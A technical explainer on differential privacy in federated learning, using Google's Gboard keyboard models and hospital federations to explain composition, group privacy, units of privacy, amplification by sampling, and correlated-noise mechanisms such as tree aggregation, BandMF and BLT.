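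By Ngo and colleagues' formula, combining updates from many phones in an early Gboard round still left the two most different updates at least 106 standard deviations apart. With the noise in the newer model, two candidate updates from one phone can be at most 1.3 standard deviations apart over the entire training run, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

Even with a limit of 11.6%, an attacker can sometimes be confident that a person took part. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people against the production model at a 1% false-positive rate, and half of them took part. The attack could correctly name up to 58 participants and would wrongly name five outsiders, so 92% of the people it named would be participants. If only ten of the 1,000 took part, it would name about one participant and ten outsiders. Stricter thresholds make each identification more reliable. At a false-positive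 rate of 0.1%, the limit is 2.5%, which is 25 times the false-positive rate, compared with less than 12 times at 1%. The guarantee ensures that such confident detections are rare, even for the person whose data stands out most.

### Copying, fine-tuning and querying the model

People can copy a released model, compress it, train it further or ask it millions of questions without weakening the differential privacy guarantee for the original data. This property is known as post-processing.

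To prove this, let f be any operation on the model and T any set of results. The result is in T exactly when the model is in S, the set of models that f maps into T. The definition limits how much one person's data can change the probability that the model is in S, so the same limit applies to the probability that the result is in T. If f is random, the argument holds for each outcome of its random choices, and therefore on average. Bun and Steinke prove the same for ρ.

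Gboard's Smart Compose feature, which offers longer suggestions as somebody types, reuses the next-word models without retraining them on users' data. Xu and colleagues therefore give it the same guarantee. If a law firm fine-tuned one of those models on its own letters, the guarantee for phone users would still hold, but the letters would have no such protection unless the firm added its own noise during fine-tuning.

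The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, because f can use any outside information. Netflix once published film ratings without names, and researchers identified some subscribers by matching the ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Dwork and Roth explain that if Netflix had published a differentially private output instead, the public reviews would have been no more useful against a subscriber in the data than against somebody outside it. The proof also assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power, whereas the key exchange in secure aggregation is safe only while nobody can work out a private key from a public one. The guarantee covers attacks that have not been invented yet, because they too will be functions of the model.

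The post-processing property does not apply when f uses the raw data again. Xu and colleagues ran smaller training runs on users' phones to choose the learning rate and the clip norm, which is the maximum length of an update, for the final run. The released model therefore depends slightly on those smaller runs too. The team did not count the privacy loss from what it calls a modest amount of tuning, so the ρ it reports covers only the final run. It later found that the best settings hardly differed between languages, which suggests that future models can skip this tuning.

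### Several releases from the same data

Each new computation on the same data gives attackers more evidence, and the privacy losses add up. If one release is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. This composition property holds even when the second computation depends on the result of the first, as it does in successive rounds of training.

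Simple addition is too pessimistic for long sequences. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps that all use a person's data, each with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0. Adding them gives ε = 10, but the privacy loss varies at random from step to step. Some outputs make it look as if the person took part and others as if they did not, so the losses partly cancel. Kairouz and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that allows for this if δ can rise slightly. For k steps, it gives

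ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this comes to about 2.2 instead of 10. For small ε, the total grows mainly with the square root of the number of steps.

With zCDP, the calculation is much easier because the values of ρ add. A step with ε = 0.01 has a ρ of at most ε²/2, or 0.00005, so 1,000 steps have a total ρ of at most 0.05, which converts to an ε of at most about 2.2. The sum is exact for Gaussian noise, which explains why Google tracks ρ through thousands of rounds and converts to ε only at the end.

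The ρ values also add up across separate products. Xu and colleagues list two Gboard models for German, one that predicts the next word (ρ = 0.48) and another that re-ranks candidate words during typing (ρ = 0.89). For a phone that contributed to both, the total is 1.37, so the ρ published for either model alone understates the phone's total privacy loss. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker could detect the phone's participation at most 9% of the time from the next-word model, 16% from the re-ranking model and 25% from the two together.

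Privacy loss also adds up over time. If a company retrained a model on the same phones every year with ρ = 0.215, the total after ten years would be 2.15, and the detection limit would rise from 4.7% to 40%. Withdrawing the old versions would not help, because somebody may have kept them. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because people's losses build up over a lifetime and across many databases. Differential privacy does not require separate companies to keep a joint total, so a person's real exposure is usually unknown.

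### Smokers who never took part

Dwork illustrates the limits of the guarantee with a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise because her insurer knows she smokes. This happens whether or not her records were in the study. She may also benefit if the finding persuades her to quit.

Differential privacy compares a study that includes a person's records with the same study without them. Suppose a study that includes Mary's records leads her insurer to raise its estimate of her cancer risk from 5% to 15%. The insurer would have reached about 15% without her records too, so by this standard the study did not violate her privacy. It would be a violation under a stricter definition, where nobody can learn anything new about her from the results.

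*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) examines this choice in connection with the 2020 US census. It rejects the before-and-after comparison because that comparison treats everything anyone learns from a release as a privacy violation, including general knowledge such as the link between smoking and cancer. Dwork adds that the researcher and the attacker may be the same party. If a doctor and an insurer read the same results, no amount of noise could let the doctor learn that smoking is dangerous while hiding it from the insurer.

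The census also produced a dispute over traits that a whole group shares. Kenny and colleagues used draft census statistics to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Predictions from the differentially private statistics were about as accurate as those from the 2010 figures, and the team concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the predictions reflected a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population, not facts taken from anybody's census form. A voter's predicted ethnicity could change if the voter moved across the country.

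The reply comes from researchers who helped to develop differential privacy. It is right about what the guarantee covers, but somebody could still use the predictions to find members of a minority. The gene patterns in Faes and colleagues' study raise the same problem. Enough noise would hide whether a given donor took part, but if gene activity differs between ancestries across the population, a useful set of patterns would still help to predict the ancestry of anyone whose blood had been analysed.

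### Does this make the guarantee weak?

Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, object that differential privacy assumes this kind of inference is acceptable. They call it non-independent reasoning, which means learning about one record from others that follow the same distribution. When it is accurate, it can disclose something private about an individual. To Mary, it matters little whether the insurer learned of her risk from her own records or from those of a thousand other smokers.

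Suppose Mary never took part in a study but her sister did, and they share a rare gene. Differential privacy limits the effect of the sister's data on the model, so an attacker can learn little about Mary from it. The protection weakens when more relatives take part. Bun and Steinke show that an algorithm that satisfies ρ-zCDP for one person satisfies k²ρ-zCDP for a group of k people. With ρ = 0.215 and a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker's chance of detecting that a whole group took part is at most 4.7% for one person, 16% for two and 83% for five. For ten relatives there is practically no limit.

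So an inference from other people's data can succeed only to the extent that many of them share the pattern. This is unavoidable, because a model that learns from a population must change when enough people's data changes. A guarantee that held at full strength for groups of every size would make the model nearly the same whatever data its clients held, and the model would be useless. No stronger version of differential privacy could therefore meet the objection and still permit learning about smoking. Preventing the inference about Mary requires stopping the study, restricting access to its results or regulating what insurers may do with them.

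A differentially private model can still reveal sensitive information about a group. If 500 employees of one company type the code name of an unannounced product on their phones, a keyboard model may learn to suggest it to strangers. The guarantee still holds for each phone, but enough people typed the name for the model to learn it. A hospital model may likewise reveal that people from one valley often carry an inherited disease, and an employer may then turn away applicants from there. The guarantee does not prevent people from using an accurate model to discriminate, nor does it ensure that the model is accurate.

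People in the valley cannot protect themselves by refusing to take part, either. The guarantee limits how much one person's data can affect the model, so one person's refusal changes it as little as their participation would. Consent forms for a federated study go only to the patients whose records it would use, so whoever approves the study has to consider the valley's other inhabitants separately.

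## Whose data counts as one individual's

Differential privacy limits how much one individual's data can change a model, but whoever trains the model decides what "one individual's data" means. The datasets D and D′ in the definition may differ by one sentence, or by all the data from one phone, person or hospital. This choice is the unit of privacy, which NIST's glossary defines as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets". Guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ (Near and Darais, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, 2023 draft, finalised by NIST in 2025).

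Suppose a phone holds 400 sentences, and seven of them contain its owner's home address. Two companies train keyboard models and both report ρ = 0.215, but one protects single sentences and the other protects whole phones. In both cases, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate detects the protected unit at most 4.7% of the time. For the company that protects phones, this limit covers all 400 sentences together. For the other company, ρ for the seven sentences with the address is 7² × 0.215, or about 10.5, so the limit on detecting them as a group is about 99%.

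The guarantee also depends on whether D′ omits the individual's data or replaces it with something else. In the three clients' noised total, removing a client changed the total by at most 12, which gave ρ = 0.125. If contributions could range from −12 to 12, replacing a 12 with a −12 would change the total by 24, which gives ρ = 0.5 for the same noise. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, therefore treat a replacement guarantee as about twice as strong as a removal guarantee with the same ε. Google's figures for Gboard use a form of removal in which the missing phone sends an update of zeros.

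### What training limits for each unit

To hide a unit, training must cap how much that unit can contribute and then add enough noise to cover the cap.

| Unit | What D′ lacks | What training caps |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One sentence, scan or row of a table | The gradient from each record at every training step |
| Device | Everything on one phone | The phone's whole update in each round it joins |
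| User | Everything from one person, on every device or at every institution | The total contribution from all of that person's data |
| Institution | Everything held by one hospital or bank | The institution's whole update in each round |

*On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) describes how to protect either single records or a client's whole dataset. To protect single records, the client computes a separate gradient for each one, scales down any that exceed the clip norm, and adds noise at every step. To protect its whole dataset, the client trains as usual and scales down only the finished update, so it can take any number of local steps without affecting the guarantee. Protecting the whole dataset gives device-level DP if the client is a phone and institution-level DP if it is a hospital. User-level DP is harder when several clients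 hold one person's data, because someone has to know which records belong to the same person.

### Why Gboard protects whole phones

Zhang and colleagues explain that protecting single examples, such as sentences, might not have stopped Google's keyboard model from memorising a user's data, because each user contributes many examples. People repeatedly type their own addresses, surnames and account numbers, details that the keyboard team most needed to keep out of the model.

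Zhang and colleagues describe the result as user-level DP. Xu and colleagues more precisely state the guarantee per device, with no limit on how much text the device holds. A timer on each phone controls how often it takes part, and the server keeps no identifiers that would link two phones to the same owner. The system can therefore cap each phone's contribution but not each person's. The per-device and user-level guarantees are the same for somebody with one phone. If a family shares a tablet, the per-device guarantee is stronger than user-level DP because it covers everything the family typed on it.

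Ponomareva and colleagues note that true person-level privacy would require a unique, stable identifier for each real person connected with each example, and that such identifiers essentially never exist. One person may open several accounts, and several people may share one.

For a person with two phones, the guarantee is weaker, and group privacy shows by how much. If each phone can change the noised total by at most Δ, the two together can change it by at most 2Δ, so

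ρ for the person = (2Δ)²/(2σ²) = 4 × Δ²/(2σ²) = 4ρ

The production English model has ρ = 0.641, but the person's ρ is about 2.56. This raises ε from 8.3 to 17.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and raises the upper bound on the detection rate from 11.6% to 48% at a 1% false-positive rate.

By contrast, when one phone contributes to two separate models, the ρ values only add, because each model has its own noise. When one person's two phones contribute to one model, the same noise has to hide both contributions. The factor of four is a worst case, in which both phones join the same rounds and push the model in the same direction. If they always joined different rounds and the server drew fresh noise for each round, the factor would be two.

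### Secrets on other people's phones

People also type about each other. Suppose five relatives discuss Anna's illness on their own phones, an example adapted from Ponomareva and colleagues. Device-level DP gives each relative its full guarantee, but Anna's illness gets only the weaker guarantee for a group of five phones, with 25 times the ρ. If hundreds of phones mentioned her illness, the model could learn it, like the code name that 500 employees typed.

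A person's secret may also be only on someone else's phone. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice writing to Bob to wish him a good recovery from surgery. If Alice types this with Gboard, the message is on her phone, so switching off training on Bob's phone doesn't keep it out of training. The limit on how much Alice's phone can change the model hides Bob's surgery as well as it hides anything she typed about herself. If ten friends send similar messages, ρ for the surgery is 100 times as high.

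Ganesh and colleagues compare three ways of handling this when a company trains a model on emails:

- If the unit is one email, the guarantee provides little protection for facts that recur in many of a person's emails, such as their religion.
- If the unit is all the emails a person sent, it covers what Bob wrote about his surgery but not what his friends wrote to him.
- If the unit is all the emails a person sent or received, the model would be nearly the same even if every email to or from Bob had said something different.

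The last unit protects Bob best, but an email from Alice to Carol about his surgery still does not count as his. This unit also protects only the contents of emails, since Ganesh and colleagues assume that D and D′ have the same pattern of senders and recipients. They think it quite unlikely that anyone could exploit this limitation with realistic data.

Federated training normally combines all of one user's data into a single capped update. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling (2026)* explains that this approach fails when an example belongs to more than one user. If Alice's email to Bob counts towards both of their updates, removing Bob's data also changes Alice's update.

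Ganesh and colleagues instead select a subset of the emails in which nobody appears in more than k emails, then apply a group guarantee for k emails. For example, the company might have five emails: one between Alice and Bob, one among Alice, Bob and Carol, one between Bob and Dan, one between Bob and Carol, and one between Carol and Dan. Bob appears in four of them. If k is 2, the company could keep only the emails between Alice and Bob, Bob and Carol, and Carol and Dan.

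Finding the largest possible subset is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers used a simple rule that considers examples with the fewest owners first and keeps each one unless it would put somebody over the limit. They tested the rule on about 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, treating the authors as the owners. With k = 2, it kept 370,019 abstracts, which is close to the best possible 374,663 but only about 22% of the data.

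The selection also favoured papers with few authors. A model trained on a random selection of the same size did noticeably better, an improvement roughly equal to that from raising ε by a factor of at least 1.4. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) adapts the selection to much larger datasets. Many users propose records at once, and a record is included only if all its owners agree.

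These methods need a list of each example's owners. Email headers provide one, but a keyboard has no record of whom a sentence is about. Gboard would have to collect information that federated learning is meant to leave on the phone to use these methods.

### Why hospitals protect records

If four hospitals of equal size train a model together, each holds a quarter of the data. Institution-level DP would require the model to be almost the same if any one hospital's data were removed. The model could then learn very little from any one hospital, although hospitals usually federate to learn from each other's patients.

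The noise would also be far too large. For a given ρ and clip norm in a single round, the server adds the same noise to the sum of the updates from four hospitals as it would to the sum from 6,500 phones, the minimum for Gboard's production models. It then divides by the number of clients, so the hospitals' average is 1,625 times as noisy as the phones'. The hospitals also join every round, and with fresh noise each time, keeping the same total ρ over 100 rounds takes ten times as much noise per round as training for a single round.

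Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) add in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that choosing clients at random can strengthen a guarantee, but not when every client takes part in every round. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a large language model with differential privacy typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. If each unit is a hospital, few federations could find that many.

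Hiding a hospital's participation may be pointless. Liu and colleagues observe that laws may require hospitals to disclose it, and that privacy regulations usually protect patients, not hospitals. They propose record-level DP inside each hospital, where each patient may be one of thousands. Each hospital can choose its own ε and δ, which helps if hospitals are subject to different laws. NIST also used records as the unit of privacy in its genomics exercise.

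Record-level DP protects a patient who has one record in one hospital. It does not hide facts about the hospital as a whole, such as an unusually high rate of infections after surgery, because these depend on many patients.

### A patient at two hospitals

Liu and colleagues assume that each person has at most one record in the whole federation, as when every pupil attends one school. Patients often have more than one. Suppose someone with heart failure has one record at each of two hospitals, and each hospital adds its own noise to give a record-level ρ of 0.215. The patient's ρ is then 0.43, which raises the detection limit at a 1% false-positive rate from 4.7% to 8%. If a single draw of noise covers the hospitals' combined updates, the patient's ρ is, in the worst case, four times the record-level ρ, as with two phones, and the limit is 16%.

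Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, ask how many institutions an attacker would have to consult to pick one person out of a population of n. In a simplified model where each institution releases a randomised yes-or-no answer, the attacker needs a number of institutions proportional to log n/ε², so halving ε quadruples that number. Once there are enough institutions, they cannot prevent identification by adding this noise independently and have to coordinate.

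Repeat visits to one hospital cause a bigger problem, because every visit may create a record. *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applies a standard group conversion to a typical training run with ε = 2.85 per record and gets ε = 2,100 for a patient with 32 records. That conversion is loose. Under zCDP, an algorithm with the same starting ε would reach only about 250, though even that gives no real protection.

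Discarding records above a per-patient limit would lose data from the people who are ill most often. Kato and colleagues propose capping each patient's total contribution instead. Each hospital computes an update from one patient's records alone and scales it down to that hospital's share of the patient's limit. With two hospitals, each might get half. Their combined contributions can't exceed the limit however many records the patient has, so the privacy guarantee covers all of the patient's records.

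To do this, the hospitals must know which patients they have in common. Kato and colleagues assume that the hospitals have already matched their records and given each patient a shared identifier. Their protocol protects each hospital's private information from the server and the other hospitals during training, but the matching happens beforehand. Unless the hospitals protect that step separately, a hospital could learn from it that one of its patients has also been treated at another.

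## How clipping and noise make the model differentially private

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) added clipping and noise to federated averaging to protect everything a phone contributes. Google still clips updates the same way, but now generates the noise differently because phones cannot meet one of the algorithm's assumptions.

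### One round with clipping and noise

A round of differentially private federated averaging has seven steps:

1. The server puts each client in the cohort with the same probability q, independently of the others, so the size of the cohort varies.
2. Each chosen client downloads the model, trains it on its own data and computes its update, u.
3. The client measures the length of its update, ‖u‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds the clip norm C, the client multiplies every entry by C/‖u‖. This shortens the update to C and keeps its direction.
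4. The server adds up the clipped updates.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of zC to every entry of the sum, where z is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by the expected size of the cohort.
7. It adds this noisy average to the model and starts the next round.

Suppose that the model has only two parameters, three phones take part, and C is 5.

| Phone | Update | Length | Clipped update | Clipped length |
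|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (6, 8) | 10 | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 3 | (0, −4) | 4 | (0, −4) | 4 |

The clipped updates add up to (5, 0). Without phone 2, the sum is (2, −4). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Leaving out phone 1 would move the sum by 2, and leaving out phone 3 would move it by 4. The difference is always the missing phone's clipped update, so no phone can move the sum by more than 5, however long its original update was.

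The noise has a standard deviation of zC, so one round costs a participating client

ρ = C²/(2(zC)²) = 1/(2z²)

With z = 1, this is 0.5. The clip norm cancels out because the noise grows in proportion to it. The number of parameters does not matter either, because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions and only the noise along the line between the two possible sums makes them harder to tell apart.

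With three phones, noise with a standard deviation of 5 makes the average useless. Dividing by three leaves a standard deviation of 1.67 per parameter, as large as the biggest entry in the true average. With 5,000 phones it falls to 0.001, so private training needs very large cohorts.

The server divides by the expected size of the cohort. The actual size depends on who takes part, so dividing by it would let a client affect the divisor as well as the sum. McMahan and colleagues show that this would double the bound on the client's influence. They also cap the weight a client can gain from having a lot of data, while plain federated averaging has no such cap.

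### How random cohorts strengthen the guarantee

Training takes thousands of rounds, and a client's ρ adds up to k/(2z²) over the k rounds it joins. McMahan and colleagues used posts by 763,430 Reddit users, an expected cohort of 5,000, z = 1 and 4,980 rounds. The average user would join about 33 rounds, which gives a ρ of about 16 and, at δ = 10⁻⁹, an ε of about 53. An ε that large offers no real protection, but they calculated an ε of only 4.6.

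The difference comes from the attacker's uncertainty about who was in each cohort. Take some outcome of a round, and let P₀ be its probability if a client stays out and P₁ its probability if the client joins. Suppose the noise ensures that P₁ ≤ e^ε·P₀. If the client joins with probability q, the probability of the outcome is

(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1))P₀

Sampling shrinks the factor e^ε to 1 + q(e^ε − 1). In the Reddit example, q is about 0.0065, so a round with ε = 1 would count as one with ε = 0.011, about a ninetieth as large. Researchers call this privacy amplification by sampling.

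The derivation leaves out δ, which Gaussian noise requires. McMahan and colleagues therefore used the moments accountant, a method that Martín Abadi and others had developed for training that protects individual records. Like zCDP, it bounds averages of the privacy loss at many values of α. For each α, it adds up the bounds over the rounds, and it converts the totals to ε only at the end.

Sampling reduces ε more when there are more clients, because a cohort of the same size is then a smaller fraction of the population. With a million clients, an expected cohort of 1,000 and z = 1, ε is 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after 1,000 rounds and 8.13 after a million. With a billion clients instead, ε is 0.88 after a million rounds. If a client joined a single round and the attacker knew which round, its ε would be about 6 by the conversion formula.

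### Why phones break the assumption

The calculation requires that every client have the same known chance of joining each round and that the attacker not know who joined. Phones take part only while idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so the number available changes with the time of day. A phone left charging all weekend is available far more often than one plugged in for an hour. The server keeps no identifiers, so it cannot calculate any phone's actual chance of being selected.

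Daly and colleagues report how many phones took part in training a Japanese keyboard model on Google's older system over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received work but never completed it. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to take part.

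*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) discusses a workaround in which phones choose their own rounds at random. A phone may then have to count the rounds the server completes while the phone is available. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier Google project that trained keyboard models with clipping and noise but offered no formal guarantee, because a strong one would have required uniform sampling.

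Without amplification, the accounting has to cover an attacker who knows exactly which rounds a phone joined. The server then has to add more noise or use it more efficiently.

### Noise that cancels between rounds

Kairouz and colleagues took the second route with an algorithm called DP-FTRL. It relies on the fact that the model after t rounds is the starting model plus all the updates so far:

w_t = w₀ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_t)

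Here u₁ is the combined update from round 1, and so on. The model's accuracy therefore depends much more on the noise in the running total than on the noise in any single round. If every round gets independent noise with variance σ², the variances add up, so the noise in the running total after 1,023 rounds has variance 1,023σ².

DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the sums in a binary tree. In a run of 1,024 rounds, the bottom level has 1,024 nodes, one for each round. The next level has 512 nodes, each the sum of two neighbouring rounds. The level above has 256 sums of four rounds, and so on up to a single node that covers the whole run. The server adds noise to each node once and builds every running total from as few nodes as possible. The running total for round 7 uses three nodes: the sum of rounds 1 to 4, the sum of rounds 5 and 6, and round 7 itself.

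Suppose each client takes part in only one round. The tree's node sizes double from 1 to 1,024, which makes 11 levels, and the client's update enters one node on each level. The client can therefore change 11 sums by up to C each. As a single vector, the sums change by at most √(C² + C² + … + C²) = √11·C. With independent noise, a client changes only one round's sum, by at most C. For the same ρ, the noise in each tree node must therefore have 11 times the variance, or 11σ².

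The running total at round 1,023 is the sum of ten nodes, since 1,023 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1. Each node has independent noise with variance 11σ², so the variance of the total is 10 × 11σ² = 110σ². The typical error is the square root of this, about 10.5σ, compared with 32σ when independent noise is added in each round.

| Round | Nodes in the running total | Variance with the tree | Variance with independent noise |
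|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11σ² | σ² |
| 63 | 6 | 66σ² | 63σ² |
| 64 | 1 | 11σ² | 64σ² |
| 1,023 | 10 | 110σ² | 1,023σ² |
| 1,024 | 1 | 11σ² | 1,024σ² |

The tree has the larger variance at the start of training, but from round 64 onwards its variance is always smaller. Kairouz and colleagues reduce the variance by a further factor of about 1.4 with a refinement that also uses the other nodes. For example, the noisy sums for rounds 1 to 512 and 513 to 1,024 add up to a second estimate of the top node.

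With the tree, the server cancels noise that it added in earlier rounds. To move the model from round 1,023 to round 1,024, it removes the noise of ten nodes and adds the noise of the top node. This step is very noisy, with a variance of 121σ², but it brings the model closer to the noiseless one. Kairouz and colleagues think that such jumps explain why momentum, which blends each step with the previous ones, improves their results.

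FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a method from online learning. Each round, it picks the model w that minimises

s·w + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

where s is the running total of the gradients and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solution is w = w₀ − s/λ, the same as taking ordinary gradient steps of size 1/λ. The important change is therefore in the noise.

The derivation above ignored that a client's update also changes the model that later cohorts train, and hence their updates. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* that ignoring this effect is safe with Gaussian noise, because later cohorts see only models that already contain the noise. They warn that this is not true for some other kinds of noise.

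### From the tree to matrix factorization

The tree is only one way to correlate the noise. To compare all of them, researchers write the rounds as a matrix. Let G be a table with one row for each round's combined update, and let A be a square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product AG then contains every running total. Now split A into two factors, A = BE, and add independent noise Z between them:

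B(EG + Z) = AG + BZ

E determines the privacy loss. If each client joins only once, one client can change EG by at most C times the length of the longest column of E. B determines the error, because the noise in the running total at round t is proportional to the length of row t of B. Shrinking one factor tends to enlarge the other.

Adding independent noise in each round corresponds to B = A, with E as the identity matrix. In the tree, E has one row for each of the 2,047 nodes and 11 ones in each column. Matrix factorization means finding the pair B and E with the smallest error at a given level of privacy.

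Even a very simple scheme beats both. In every round, the server adds fresh noise and subtracts a fraction λ of the fresh noise from the round before:

noise in round t = z_t − λz_(t−1)

Here z_t is the fresh noise, and λ is unrelated to the penalty above. Most of the old noise cancels in the running total, leaving z_t + (1 − λ)(z₁ + … + z_(t−1)). But an attacker who sees every round can undo some of the cancellation. In the matrix picture, a client's update appears at full strength in its own row of EG, then at strengths λ, λ² and so on in the rows below. The squared length of a column of E is then up to 1/(1 − λ²), and the variance of the fresh noise must increase by the same factor.

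Pillutla and colleagues recommend λ = 1 − 1/√n for n rounds, which is 31/32 for 1,024 rounds. The fresh noise then needs about 16.3 times the variance, and the noise in the running total at round 1,023 has about twice the variance of one fresh draw. Its variance is therefore about 32σ², less than a third of the tree's 110σ². For much longer runs, the tree's total has less noise, because its variance grows with the square of log n and that of the simple scheme grows with √n. After about a million rounds, the variance is about 420σ² for the tree and 1,024σ² for the simple scheme.

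Pillutla and colleagues also tested a toy problem with two parameters and 40 steps, using a factorization chosen to minimize the worst-case error. Compared with independent noise, the typical error was higher in a single gradient (1.70 versus 1.10) but lower in the running total (2.34 versus 6.02). Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues proved in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) that correlated noise also improves the trained model for linear regression.

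Banded matrix factorization, or BandMF, lets each round's update enter only a limited number of consecutive rows of EG. When Google switched one production keyboard model from the tree to BandMF and kept everything else fixed, ρ fell from 0.52 to 0.24. But the server has to store one model-sized block of noise for every row in the band, which comes to about 2.6 billion numbers for a keyboard model with 6.4 million parameters and a band of 400 rows. Engineers also have to choose the number of rounds and the band width before training, when they can only guess how long each phone will wait between turns.

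*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a replacement called the buffered linear Toeplitz mechanism, or BLT. The server keeps a few model-sized buffers, usually four. Each round it

- draws fresh noise and subtracts a fixed fraction of each buffer from it,
- adds the result to that round's combined update,
- shrinks each buffer by its own fixed rate and adds the same result to it.

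The simple scheme above is a BLT with a single buffer. Several buffers that fade at different speeds can approximate much more complicated cancellation patterns. With four buffers, eight numbers describe the mechanism, and it can run for any number of rounds. For the same keyboard model, this mechanism stores about 26 million numbers, compared with about 70 million for the tree.

BandMF still adds slightly less noise in theory when engineers guess the settings correctly. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) compares a range of factorizations over 2,048 rounds with eight participations per client, and BandMF has the lowest error when there is no amplification. In Google's production runs, the guesses were often wrong. For a Spanish model trained with BandMF, engineers assumed that phones would wait 400 rounds between turns, but they waited about 300. Switching to BLT lowered ρ from 0.29 to 0.16 at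 about the same accuracy. For an Indonesian model that had used the tree, the switch lowered ρ from 0.94 to 0.20. By May 2025, every federated language model in Gboard had a differential privacy guarantee.

### How often one phone may take part

When a phone takes part more than once, its updates can add up within the same noisy sum. In the 1,024-round tree, participating once moves the nodes by a squared distance of at most 11C². If a phone joins two rounds at least 512 apart, its updates share only the top node, which moves by up to 2C, while 20 other nodes each move by up to C. The squared distance is then at most 20C² + 4C² = 24C². If the phone joins rounds 1 and 2, its updates share ten nodes, and the squared distance is at most 2C² + 10 × 4C² = 42C². The privacy loss, measured by ρ, is proportional to the squared distance, so joining rounds 1 and 2 makes it 1.75 times as large as joining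 rounds at least 512 apart.

The calculation is easy to get wrong. In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that one client can contribute to the same node several times. They later corrected the theorem and the affected image-classification results.

With BandMF, a phone's turns do not overlap if they are further apart than the width of the band. Their squared distances then add up, so the total for three turns is three times that for one.

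The privacy budget therefore depends on the noise, the maximum number of times a phone can take part, and the minimum separation between its turns. The separation limits the number of turns, because in a run of T rounds, a phone whose turns must be at least b rounds apart can take part at most T/b times, rounded up.

The size of the population limits b. If no phone may return within b rounds, then any b consecutive cohorts must have no phones in common. One million phones can fill 153 complete cohorts of 6,500, so b can be at most 153. A phone could then take part up to 20 times in a run of 3,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are hard to achieve for a population this small.

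In Google's older system, the timer on each phone enforces the separation, usually with a wait of two to six days. The timer counts hours rather than rounds, so engineers can determine the actual separation only from when the rounds finished. The four next-word models below all used the tree, a cohort of 6,500 and z = 7.

| Model | Phones (millions) | Rounds | Largest possible separation | Actual separation | Maximum participations | ρ |
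|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 127 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 647 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English, US | 13 | 2,800 | 2,000 | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 2,553 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |

*The largest possible separation is the estimated number of phones divided by 6,500.*

The US model had a large population but a timer of only two days. When Google trained another US model with a six-day timer and about half as many rounds, each phone took part at most twice, at least 622 rounds apart. The tree calculation gives ρ = 24/(2 × 7²) = 0.245 for this model, and Xu and colleagues report 0.25.

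A larger cohort means phones take part again sooner, but it can still improve the guarantee. Doubling both the cohort and the noise multiplier leaves the noise in the average unchanged. Each phone takes part about twice as often, but each turn adds a quarter as much to ρ, so ρ roughly halves if the turns do not overlap. For a Brazilian model, Google raised the cohort from 6,500 to 12,000 and the noise multiplier from 8.7 to 16.1. The separation between a phone's turns fell from 2,001 rounds to 1,181, and phones could take part twice instead of once, but ρ still fell from 0.022 to 0.014.

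The length of the run also affects how many turns a phone can take. With a separation of 999 rounds, a phone can join rounds 1, 1,000 and 1,999, so the privacy analysis of a 2,000-round run has to account for three turns. Stopping at round 1,998 reduces this to two and gives up only two rounds of training. Daly and colleagues likewise advise choosing the number of rounds and the cohort size so that training stops just before phones would need another turn.

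Their newer system removes much of the guesswork by having phones upload encrypted training data in advance, so the trusted hardware can decide which uploads to use in each round. It can give every phone the same number of turns and space them as widely as the population allows. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a phone took part at most eight times in the older system, at least 561 rounds apart, and at most three times in the newer one, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same ρ of 0.232, the older system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the newer one needed 5.16.

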